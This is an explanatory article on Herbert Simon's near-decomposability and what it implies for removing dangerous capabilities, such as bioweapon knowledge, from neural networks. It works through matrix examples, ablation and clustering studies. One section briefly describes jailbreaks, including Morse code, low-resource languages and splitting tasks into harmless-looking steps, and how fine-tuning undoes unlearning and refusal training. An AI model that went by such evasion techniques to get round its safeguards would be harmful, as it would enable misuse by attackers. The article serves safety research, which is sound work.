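# Near-decomposability and the removal of dangerous capabilities from neural networks

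## What is a nearly decomposable system, and what is capability removal?

In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. The American social scientist Herbert A. Simon set out the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a paper on what organisms, firms, molecules and other complex systems have in common. Capability removal, a much newer subject, means taking one ability out of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, while leaving its other abilities unchanged.

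Whether a developer could delete a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen and keep the rest depends on the network's internal organisation. The developer can cut that knowledge out if it sits in a few places that do little else. But if the model also uses those places for vaccine research and school biology, removing them damages those abilities too.

Models already give practical help with laboratory biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that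 could support such weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). A company can block users while it runs a model on its own servers, but once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can copy and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

### Simon's account of near-decomposability

Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole. He observed that such systems are often hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to some level that the investigator treats as elementary. A hierarchy in this sense does not need a chain of command. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, families form villages or tribes,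 and a book divides into chapters, sections and paragraphs.

The parts of a subsystem need not be physically close together either. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, and he suggested defining hierarchy by the intensity of interaction. That definition suits neural networks, because where a part is stored in a computer's memory has no effect on which other parts it influences.

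In many hierarchies, interactions within a subsystem are orders of magnitude stronger than interactions between subsystems. Two employees in the same department generally deal with each other more than two employees in different departments do, and the forces within a molecule exceed the forces between molecules. In a rarefied gas, the forces between molecules are negligible, so a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone. Simon called such a system decomposable. In a denser gas, these forces are still weak but no longer negligible, and the system is nearly decomposable.

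His example is a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

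Heat flow follows a set of equations, and Simon arranged their coefficients in a matrix. The entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. It is large if the two share a partition within a room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they have no wall in common. With the cubicles of each room listed together, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Simon's own illustration has eight cubicles in three rooms, which gives this pattern:

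| | Room A (3 cubicles) | Room B (2 cubicles) | Room C (3 cubicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | large entries | at most ε | at most ε |
| **Room B** | at most ε | large entries | at most ε |
| **Room C** | at most ε | at most ε | large entries |

Every entry outside the blocks is at most ε (epsilon), a small number. This limits the coupling between rooms, which is how strongly one room's state affects another's.

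Simon summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem's behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Both propositions follow from the form of the matrix, by a theorem that Simon and the economist Albert Ando had published in 1961.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two propositions. Two rooms each have two cubicles, all of equal size. The coefficient is 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles that face each other across the room wall. A temperature gap inside a room then halves about every 21 minutes, almost regardless of the other room. The gap between the two rooms' average temperatures halves about every 35 hours. Each room's average depends on the other room only through that room's average,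 not on how heat is distributed among its cubicles. Simon remarked that once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) separates the hierarchy of interaction strengths, which describes a system's structure, from the two propositions, which describe its behaviour. The distinction is useful because an investigator can read the structure off a wiring diagram but has to watch the system run to learn how it behaves.

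Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were rare among all conceivable systems, since a matrix filled in at random will almost never have large entries only in its blocks. He called them "vanishingly few", though he added that the number depends on how small one requires ε to be. But he found them far from rare in nature, where he thought it unusual for every variable to have links of almost equal strength to almost every other.

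Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and the subsystems that an investigator finds depend on the threshold, ε. Simon explained that in chemistry, setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides the system into molecules. He also had to loosen his definition to allow for exceptions within a system. Most parts of an economy have strong links to only a few others, but consumption has strong links to most of them.

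### How a language model works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which are the strengths of connections between simple units called neurons. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers measure its errors with the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

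Training reduces the average loss by gradient descent. An algorithm works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The ordinary procedure does not reserve separate parameters for virology and poetry, and any example may change any parameter. Developers call this first, most expensive stage pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

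Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the text, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes different roles for the two main components of each layer. Attention, which consists of several units called heads working in parallel, mostly moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately, and often transforms information or retrieves facts.

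Neither component replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing *h* for the vectors as they enter a layer, the layer does this:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the initial representation of the tokens plus everything that earlier attention and MLP components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that every attention head and every neuron within those layers also takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

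The residual stream is a channel that every layer uses, so it looks more like consumption in Simon's economy than like a wall between rooms. Space in it is also scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one. But components that share a channel aren't necessarily strongly coupled. Each attention head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can write to separate parts and never interact, so we have to measure the coupling in each network.

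Some transformers have more visible divisions. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts are natural candidates for Simon's rooms, but despite their name, they may not specialise in subjects that a person would recognise.

Researchers test what a part does by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measuring what changes. In a transformer, this deletes one term of the running sum or holds it constant. It also changes the input to every later component, because each computes its own term from that sum.

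### Removal and refusal

A capability here is the ability to perform a kind of task. Researchers measure it by accuracy on a test or by loss on text from the relevant domain. To specify which capability to remove, they usually assemble a forget set, representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, representing what it should keep. After a perfect removal, the model would perform no better on the forget set than a model never trained on the subject, and its performance on the retain set would be unchanged.

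Developers can pursue capability removal at different points in a model's life. The earliest method is data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a model's capabilities come directly from its training text. Filtering needs no theory of how the network is organised, so it is a natural baseline for other methods. However, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that labelling harmful text is expensive at scale, and that even a small amount of mislabelled material could give rise to a dangerous capability. They work on an alternative that, during training, steers the unwanted knowledge into a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards.

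In unlearning, the developer changes a finished model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never learned the forget set. Typically, the developer trains the model further to raise the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Bengio and colleagues say that current unlearning methods make models substantially safer, but that the results can be fragile and the methods can damage other capabilities. We would expect such damage if the two kinds of knowledge share parameters.

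The most common safeguard built into models is training them, with examples and human feedback, to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way declines to explain how to weaponise a virus, but the knowledge can remain in its parameters, because the training changes when the model answers and not necessarily whether it can. Attackers can then extract the knowledge with "jailbreaks", prompts that avoid triggering the refusal. They could not do this if the model truly lacked the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe jailbreaks that use Morse code or languages scarce in the training data, and others that break dangerous tasks into harmless-looking steps. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most of the older jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

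The difference is even greater for published models, because an attacker can retrain them. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo protections added after pre-training with little compute. These protections include both unlearning and refusal training.

This makes it hard to tell removal from refusal by asking questions. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology and a model that suppresses it may both fail the same test. Further training helps to distinguish them. If a little relevant data brings the capability back, a process called relearning, then much of it was probably still there. If the model needs about as much data as one that never had the capability, the removal was probably real. Even real removal may not last, because someone who has the missing data can train the model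 on it. In a study of models trained on proteins, the AI Security Institute found data filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### From understanding a system to cutting it

Simon argued that near-decomposability lets an observer understand a complex system while ignoring most of its detail. For example, someone studying the relations between two nations does not need to follow how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other. He also argued, through a parable about watchmakers, that complex systems evolve faster when they are built from stable intermediate parts. The ecologist Simon Levin also emphasises evolution and self-organisation in *The Architect of Complexity*, his commentary on the paper.

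Later scientists mostly took up the part about understanding. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes the resulting assumption that researchers can study the components of a nearly decomposable system in isolation, to some approximation, and then combine what they learn to explain the whole. This assumption justifies analyzing the components separately, but it doesn't guarantee that the physical system will work as before if one is removed.

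Removing part of a system can change the long-run outcome even when that part is only weakly coupled to the rest. Suppose the first of the two rooms described earlier starts at an average of 20 degrees and the second at 10. Left alone, both end at 15. If a builder removes the second room on the first day and insulates the gap, the first room's temperature hardly changes over the next hour, as Simon's short-run proposition would suggest. A week later, the room is still at 20 degrees, five degrees warmer than it would have been.

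One of Simon's own examples is Alexander the Great's empire, which broke after his death into some of the major subsystems from which he had assembled it. Those subsystems outlived the empire, whereas a developer who removes a capability wants the larger system to survive. Simon wrote that his ideas might have relevance to other kinds of complex systems, but that "application would be too strong a term". Using near-decomposability to judge whether part of a neural network can be removed safely extends his theory, and it needs conditions that he had no reason to state, such as the absence of a second copy of the capability elsewhere in the network.

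## When can a subsystem be removed without disturbing the rest?

A subsystem can be removed safely if the rest hardly depends on it for the tasks we want to keep, or if something simple can replace it. Near-decomposability makes both conditions more likely but doesn't guarantee either. This is because the theorem behind Simon's two propositions permits different simplifications in the short run and in the long run.

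### The Simon-Ando theorem

In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves in the short run like a set of subsystems that do not interact, and in the long run like an aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem.

The theorem covers linear systems in general, but it is easiest to state for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Let *x*(*t*) be the list of probabilities of being in each state at step *t*, and let *P* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Then

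*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) *P*

Dividing the states into two groups splits *P* into four blocks. *P*₁₁ and *P*₂₂ contain the moves within each group, *P*₁₂ the moves from group 1 to group 2, and *P*₂₁ the moves back. If *P*₁₂ and *P*₂₁ were both zero, the groups would be completely separate. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise result for nearly separate groups. For any margin of error, there is a coupling limit, ε, and a time, *T*, such that if *P* is within ε of a completely separated matrix, the following approximations hold to within that margin.

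Before time *T*, each group evolves as if the other did not exist:

*x*₁(*t*) ≈ *x*₁(0) *P*₁₁ᵗ

At all times, the total probability in each group approximately follows a small system of its own, with one variable per group. After *T*, the probability within a group also has a fixed shape, *v*₁, so the total is enough to recover the probability of each state:

*x*₁(*t*) ≈ (total in group 1 at time *t*) × *v*₁

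*Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* (Shpak, Stadler and colleagues), which applies the theorem to evolving populations, explains the two time scales through the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which certain patterns shrink at each step. In the two-room example above, a gap inside a room is multiplied by less than 0.14 each hour, and the gap between the rooms by 0.98. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the early stage by multiplying the matrix by itself repeatedly. After fairly few multiplications, all the rows within a diagonal block look alike, which means that the starting point within the group no longer affects where the process is now.

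How small ε must be depends on what happens inside the groups, so no single value works for every system. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between subsystems, how sensitive each subsystem is to small errors, and how far each is from splitting into pieces itself. For example, if the partitions inside a room insulated as well as its walls, the room's temperature would even out no faster than the building's, and there would be no separate short run.

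If there is a period when each subsystem can be treated as settled on its own, it eventually ends. Peruzzo, Guță and Ticozzi (2026) extend the theory to quantum systems in *Stochastic Complementation of Quantum Channels* and bound the error of this approximation. One part of their bound grows with time and with the leakage between subsystems, and another shrinks as each subsystem settles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first part adds 0.001 per step and the second starts at 1 and halves at every step. The total falls from 0.5 after one step to 0.011 after ten, then rises back to 0.5 after 500, so the approximation is good only in between.

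The original theorem also requires every state in the system to belong to exactly one group, and every group to settle before any of them leaks much. Yu and colleagues see little reason for such uniformity to arise by itself in a large, varied network, so they prove a local version that assesses one group at a time with a score called severability. The score is the average of retention and mixing, which each range from 0 to 1. Retention is the probability that a random walker starting in the group has not yet left it, and mixing measures how completely the walker's position has become independent of its starting point. Both depend only on the links going out from the group's own states, so an investigator can score one part of a network without mapping the rest.

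### Summarising a subsystem and deleting it

The two rooms that start at 20 and 10 degrees show the difference in numbers. With a coupling of 0.01 per hour, the gap between them shrinks at twice that rate, because one room cools while the other warms. The warm room's temperature after *t* hours is therefore

15 + 5*e*^(−0.02*t*)

With the cold room sealed off, it stays at 20. The two cases therefore differ by 5(1 − *e*^(−0.02*t*)) degrees, which is 0.10 after one hour and 4.32 after 100 hours. The same calculation with better-insulated walls gives the other rows of this table.

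| Coupling per hour | Difference after 1 hour | After 100 hours | After 1,000 hours | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10° | 4.32° | 5.00° | 5° |
| 0.001 | 0.01° | 0.91° | 4.32° | 5° |
| 0.0001 | 0.001° | 0.10° | 0.91° | 5° |

Weaker coupling delays the difference but does not reduce its final size. A tester who checked the best-insulated building after 100 hours would find a difference of a tenth of a degree and might reasonably conclude that the cold room did not matter.

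Summarising the cold room works much better than deleting it, because its average temperature is enough to predict the warm room's average at any time. What an observer can leave out changes over time. Before the cubicles even out, the observer can ignore the other room but needs a thermometer in every cubicle. For a while after that, the observer can still ignore the other room and needs only one thermometer. Once enough heat has crossed the wall, the observer needs to track both rooms, though one thermometer in each is still enough. Shpak and colleagues describe this last stage in general terms as one where the system is no longer decomposable but remains nearly aggregable, meaning that one variable per subsystem is enough.

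Yu and colleagues tested summarising on a standard model of an electrical grid, made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few extra lines. They replaced one copy with a single variable and simulated the whole grid. The other copies behaved much as before. When they instead divided the grid into two arbitrary pieces and replaced one of them in the same way, the simulation went badly wrong. The three copies had severability scores between 0.75 and 0.81, and the arbitrary pieces scored 0.61 and 0.65. The scores differed much less than the simulation results did. Even in the successful test, they did not run the grid with the copy removed and nothing in its place.

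Economists rely on the same distinction, usually without spelling it out. Ando and Simon wrote that their result justifies ignoring weak links in partial equilibrium studies, which examine one market while taking the rest of the economy as given. Simon also cites *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, a 1962 paper in which Ando and the economist Franklin Fisher took the subject further. "Ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal". An economist who ignores the steel market while studying wheat assumes that steel carries on roughly as it was, and deletion breaks that assumption.

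Long-run effects matter in a language model, even though each token passes through a fixed number of layers, because the model takes its own output as input when it generates text. A small change early in a long answer can affect everything that follows. A measure of damage that does not depend on time is therefore useful.

### How much damage a deletion does

Suppose that part 1 of a system depends on itself, on part 2 and on some outside input, *b*₁, and that it has settled into a steady state:

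*x*₁ = *W*₁₁*x*₁ + *W*₁₂*x*₂ + *b*₁

Here *W*₁₁ contains the strengths of the links within part 1, and *W*₁₂ those of the links from part 2 into part 1. Moving the *x*₁ terms to one side and solving gives

*x*₁ = (*I* − *W*₁₁)⁻¹ (*W*₁₂*x*₂ + *b*₁)

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Deleting part 2 sets *x*₂ to zero, so part 1 loses

(*I* − *W*₁₁)⁻¹ *W*₁₂ *x*₂

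The disturbance to part 1 is the product of amplification, coupling and signal. The signal, *x*₂, is the output of part 2 before its removal. The coupling, *W*₁₂, determines how much of that signal reaches part 1, and is the only one of the three factors that Simon's ε restricts. The amplification, (*I* − *W*₁₁)⁻¹, equals *I* + *W*₁₁ + *W*₁₁² + … when that series converges, with one term for each further step the disturbance takes inside part 1. In a network without loops, the series has finitely many terms.

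Removing a part can therefore do great damage even when its coupling to the rest is only 0.01. Suppose that part 1 contains two quantities. The first has no feedback and receives 10 from outside, so it settles at 10. The second receives nothing from outside, but it feeds 99% of its own value back into itself and gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 from part 2, which has a value of 10. Feedback of 0.99 multiplies this input by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the second quantity also settles at 10. Deleting part 2 leaves the first quantity unchanged and reduces the second to zero. With feedback of 0.5, the second quantity would have settled at 0.2, so the deletion would have reduced it by only 0.2.

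Many weak links can also add up, because ε limits each entry of the matrix but not their sum. If 10,000 units each contribute 0.001 to a unit outside the subsystem, all with the same sign, deleting them changes that unit's input by 10. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.1. So we can't judge the damage from the size of the largest link alone.

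Replacing part 2 with its average output, *x̄*₂, is often gentler than setting it to zero. The error is then

(*I* − *W*₁₁)⁻¹ *W*₁₂ (*x*₂ − *x̄*₂)

When part 2's output is replaced with its mean, only the variation in that output causes damage. In the example with feedback of 0.99, suppose the output ranges from 9.5 to 10.5 across different inputs, with a mean of 10. The error is then at most 0.5, whereas deletion causes an error of about 10. But if the output switches between 0 and 20, the mean is still 10 and the error is 10 every time. Part 2 never produces a value of 10 in that case, so the rest of the system may never have received one.

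Strong coupling is harmless on questions where the signal term is zero. Suppose that part 2 outputs 10 on virology questions and 0 on all others. Deleting it changes nothing on the other questions, however strong the coupling, because the signal term there is zero. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula only approximates their behavior and is reliable only for small changes. Removing an important part is rarely a small change, so researchers have to measure the effect by ablation instead of calculating it from the weights.

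### Repairing the gap

Deleting a part also cuts every route that ran through it. The mathematician Carl Meyer worked out in 1989 what it would take to restore those routes exactly. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, give the formula for his construction, the stochastic complement. For a Markov chain with two groups of states, where the second is the one to remove, it is

*S* = *P*₁₁ + *P*₁₂ (*I* − *P*₂₂)⁻¹ *P*₂₁

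The first term contains the moves that stay within group 1. The second covers moves in which the process leaves group 1, spends any number of steps in group 2, and comes back. *S* therefore describes the chain seen by an observer who records only the steps spent in group 1. Meyer and Wessell note that if the original matrix is a transition matrix in which every state can reach every other, *S* is one too. Its probabilities still add up to 1, whereas those in *P*₁₁ alone do not.

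A small invented chain has three states, of which we want to remove C.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| **B** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If C is removed without a repair, the process moves to the missing state on one in every hundred visits to A, and less than 1% of the probability remains after 1,000 steps. The exact repair adds 0.01 to the probability of moving from A to B, because every path through C eventually leads to B. The repaired chain then spends 1.02 times as long in B as in A, as in the original. A cruder repair, which scales up A's remaining probabilities until they total 1, would make it spend 1.01 times as long.

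The exact repair is small when the coupling is weak. Peruzzo and colleagues proved for their quantum version that the repair's size equals the leakage out of the part being kept, and in the example both are 0.01. But choosing the right repair takes more information than measuring its size, because we had to know that C always leads to B, which is a fact about the part we meant to discard.

Meyer's exact repair, the stochastic complement, preserves the proportions within a part, such as the balance between two cubicles, but not the part's overall level, which depends on exchanges with the rest. In the two-room example, with steps of one hour, each room keeps 0.99 of its temperature and takes 0.01 of the other's. The stochastic complement of the warm room is 0.99 + 0.01 × (1/0.01) × 0.01 = 1, which describes a sealed room. The builder who insulated the gap had therefore already made this repair,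 and the room still ended five degrees too warm. Recovering the level takes a second, smaller matrix that describes the coupling between the parts.

The long-run share of time a process spends in each group can be very sensitive to small errors in the coupling. Suppose a process moves from group 1 to group 2 with probability 0.001 per step and back with the same probability, so it spends half its time in each. If the return probability is actually 0.003, an error of only 0.002, the share of time in group 1 is three quarters. *A Revised Stochastic Complementation Algorithm for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* describes such problems as ill-conditioned and reports that many methods lose accuracy on them. It introduces an algorithm that computes accurate solutions, so the problem is manageable when the matrix is known precisely. For a neural network, we would have to estimate the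 coupling from behaviour, and small errors could matter a good deal.

When the goal is to remove a dangerous capability, an exact repair would also reproduce everything the deleted part did for the rest of the network, including whatever made it dangerous. The developer wants a repair that works on the retain set and fails on the forget set, which is possible only if the deleted part does something different on the two sets.

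### The consumption sector and other objections

Simon's exception for consumption is harmless when describing an economy but more serious when removing part of one. Two industries with almost no direct dealings can affect each other through consumers who earn their wages from one and spend them on the other. Suppose the direct coupling between the industries is 0.001, each has a coupling of 0.3 with consumption, and consumption amplifies what it receives by a factor of 2. The indirect coupling is 0.3 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 180 times the direct one, so the entry for the two industries omits nearly all of their interaction. How easily an industry can be removed depends heavily on how much detail passes through a hub like consumption. Simon observed that a commodity's price depends mostly on a few other commodities, plus some aggregates such as the average price level. If other industries respond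 only to that level, anything that holds it steady can replace a missing industry.

Simon defended his wider view with his "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. But he also wondered whether the world merely looks hierarchical because we fail to understand the parts that are not. He thought evolution gave good reason to believe the hierarchy is real, but admitted that this "may not be the whole truth".

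According to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, the philosophers of science William Wimsatt, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposability as a property that varies continuously. It ranges from aggregate systems, whose parts can be studied separately, to integrated systems, in which most parts constantly affect most others. Bechtel and Richardson treat localisation, the assignment of each function to a physical component, as a hypothesis that guides research. On this view, an investigator should find out where a system lies on the scale before assuming that it is nearly decomposable.

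The same paper rejects the assumption altogether for brains. It argues that one function can be spread over many physical components and that one component can serve several functions. It quotes the ecologist Richard Levins on systems whose parts "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". This is a persuasive reason not to take separability for granted, but it does not show that no part of such a system is separable. Yu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a network built from people's word associations in which the word "nature" belonged to five different components and some nearby words belonged to none. Deleting any one of the five would damage the other four wherever they overlap, but the network still had recognisable components. Separability is also easier to test in artificial networks than in brains, because researchers can switch off any part, observe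 the result and then restore the original.

### Five conditions for removal

The two derivations, together with the purpose of removing a capability, lead to five removability conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling | On the tasks worth keeping, the part has little effect on the rest, even after amplification | Simon's short-run proposition |
| Simple interface | A constant, or a few numbers, can replace whatever the rest still needs from the part | Simon's long-run proposition |
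| Selectivity | The part serves the target capability and little else | Added for removal |
| No copy elsewhere | No other part can supply the capability | Added for removal |
| Persistence under further training | The capability does not come back easily when someone trains the model again | Added for removal |

Even measuring the first condition requires some judgment. Meyer and Wessell define an uncoupling measure, the sum of the entries outside the diagonal blocks divided by the sum of all entries. They stress that no particular value makes a system nearly uncoupled, and that the best division can be found exactly only for very small problems. The rows of a real matrix are rarely already sorted into blocks, as *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* points out, so an investigator usually has to find the parts before measuring how separate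 they are.

Selectivity is a separate requirement because Simon's matrix records how strongly the parts interact, not what they do. A block could be almost perfectly isolated and still handle both pathogen design and vaccine research. Removing it would leave every other block undisturbed, but the model would lose both abilities. Simon wanted to know whether he could study a department separately from the rest of the firm, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the department does one job or two.

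Removing a subsystem eliminates a capability only if no other part can perform the same task, and near-decomposability may make this condition harder to meet. Simon noted that hierarchical systems usually consist of a few kinds of subsystem repeated in various arrangements, as all proteins consist of about twenty kinds of amino acid. He welcomed this redundancy because it makes complex systems easier to describe, but it is a problem for removal. If two parts can each perform the task alone, deleting either one changes nothing, and a researcher who ablates them one at a time may conclude that neither is involved.

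Persistence concerns a different process from the one Simon's matrix describes. His coefficients stay fixed while heat flows, but training changes the weights. Shpak and colleagues found a similar contrast in evolution. Under point mutation, which changes one position in a gene sequence at a time, a wide range of populations meet the Simon-Ando conditions if mutations are rare enough. The conditions appear hard to meet under recombination, which mixes the sequences of two parents. The possible sequences are the same in both cases, and only the way of moving between them differs. Similarly, two parts of a network may hardly interact when the model answers a question, yet further training can use one of them to rebuild what the other contained.

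Near-decomposability therefore does not guarantee that a subsystem can be removed successfully. Even when the links between blocks are very weak, removal can fail because a block serves several functions, because a second block can do the same work, or because small influences accumulate, as they did in the sealed room.

A subsystem can sometimes be removed without disturbing the rest even if the two interact strongly. A trailer changes how a lorry brakes, turns and accelerates, but the driver can unhitch it and drive away because the lorry was built to run without one. A developer could try to give a network the same property by training it on ordinary text with a chosen part switched off, so that the remaining parameters learn to work without it. That part could then interact strongly with the rest on dangerous subjects and still be removable, provided that the rest had not learned those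 subjects too.

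## Do trained networks have weakly connected parts?

Ordinary training produces clusters of strongly connected units, but the links between clusters are usually far too strong for the network to be nearly decomposable. How separate the clusters appear also depends on what one measures and whether the units are single neurons or directions that combine many neurons.

### Choosing a matrix

Simon had an obvious matrix for his building, because only heat moved between the cubicles. A neural network offers at least three candidates.

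The weights between units are the easiest to obtain, since anyone with a copy of the model can read them without running it. Like Simon's coefficients, each one sets how strongly one unit's output affects another's input. But a large weight does nothing if the unit behind it never activates, and two large weights with opposite signs can cancel. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, changes the weight matrix but not the network's behaviour.

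Correlations between activations avoid these problems because they come from running the network on real data. However, two units can be highly correlated because both respond to the word "virus", without either affecting the other, so a high correlation does not show coupling in Simon's sense.

The third candidate is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for two parameters measures how much a small change in one alters the effect of changing the other. A similar interaction can be calculated for two units by taking the rise in loss when both are switched off and subtracting the rises when each is switched off alone. If switching off unit A raises the loss by 1, switching off unit B raises it by 1, and switching off both raises it by 2, the interaction is zero. If A and B are copies of each other, switching off either one may leave the loss unchanged, while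 switching off both raises it by 2, so the interaction is 2. The Hessian is the closest of the three candidates to what removal requires, but it describes only small changes and differs from one dataset to another. It is also very large, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

In 2007 the engineer Hod Lipson gave a reason for using second derivatives, arguing that a part is less modular the more its contribution to the whole depends on elements outside it. In *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), Lange, Rolnick and Kording applied this idea to 249 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They grouped the 64 units in each hidden layer by several measures of similarity. Upstream measures, such as correlation, compare how units respond to inputs, and downstream measures, such as the Hessian, compare how units affect the output.

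They expected all the measures to group the units similarly. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families produced very different groups. This is a problem for removing a capability selectively, which requires a part that responds only to the dangerous subject and affects only the answers about it. An investigator who finds a cluster by one kind of measure therefore still has to check the other. Digit recognition may have no natural modules, though, so the two kinds of measure might agree better on a task that has them.

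### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, chose the weights. They treated each neuron as a point in a graph and joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges, with the absolute value of the weight as the strength of each edge. They then divided the graph into *k* clusters, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, and scored the division with the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

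Here *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges leaving cluster *i*. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), adds up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the cluster, so edges inside the cluster count twice. A low score means that little of each cluster's connection strength leads out of it.

A graph with four units shows how the score works. Units 1 and 2 are in one layer and units 3 and 4 in the next, with these edge strengths:

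| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Unit 2** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The natural clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The two weak edges between them have a total strength of 0.2, and each cluster has a volume of 2, so the normalised cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.1, so on average 10% of the edge strength at a cluster leads out of it. If we put each layer in its own cluster, every edge runs between clusters and the normalised cut rises to 2, the maximum for two clusters.

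A low normalised cut also means slow mixing. Imagine a walker who moves from unit to unit, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its strength. In the four-unit graph, the walker changes cluster with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance of being in the starting cluster after *t* steps is

½ + ½ × 0.8ᵗ

which falls from 0.9 after one step to about 0.55 after ten. With weak edges of 0.01 and strong ones of 0.99, the factor becomes 0.98, and the chance after ten steps is still 0.91. This is the same factor by which the temperature gap between the two rooms shrank each hour. *GANC* (2011), a paper on clustering algorithms, links the normalised cut to a graph's conductance, a standard measure of how easily a walker escapes from part of it. For larger graphs, Filan and colleagues cite a set of results called the Cheeger inequalities, which relate the ease of dividing a graph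 to the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from its edges. The walk is only a way to describe the weights, however. A real signal moves forward through the layers, and the walker can also go back.

Any network with a few large weights will contain some clusters by chance. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and compared its score with the original's. Most of their small networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. The researchers pruned 90% of the weights after training, keeping the larger ones. They also tested dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. The next table shows the average share of edge strength leaving a cluster, converted from their scores for pruned networks with four clusters.

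| Images | Dropout | Trained network | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 50% | 51% |
| Digits | Yes | 46% | 51% |
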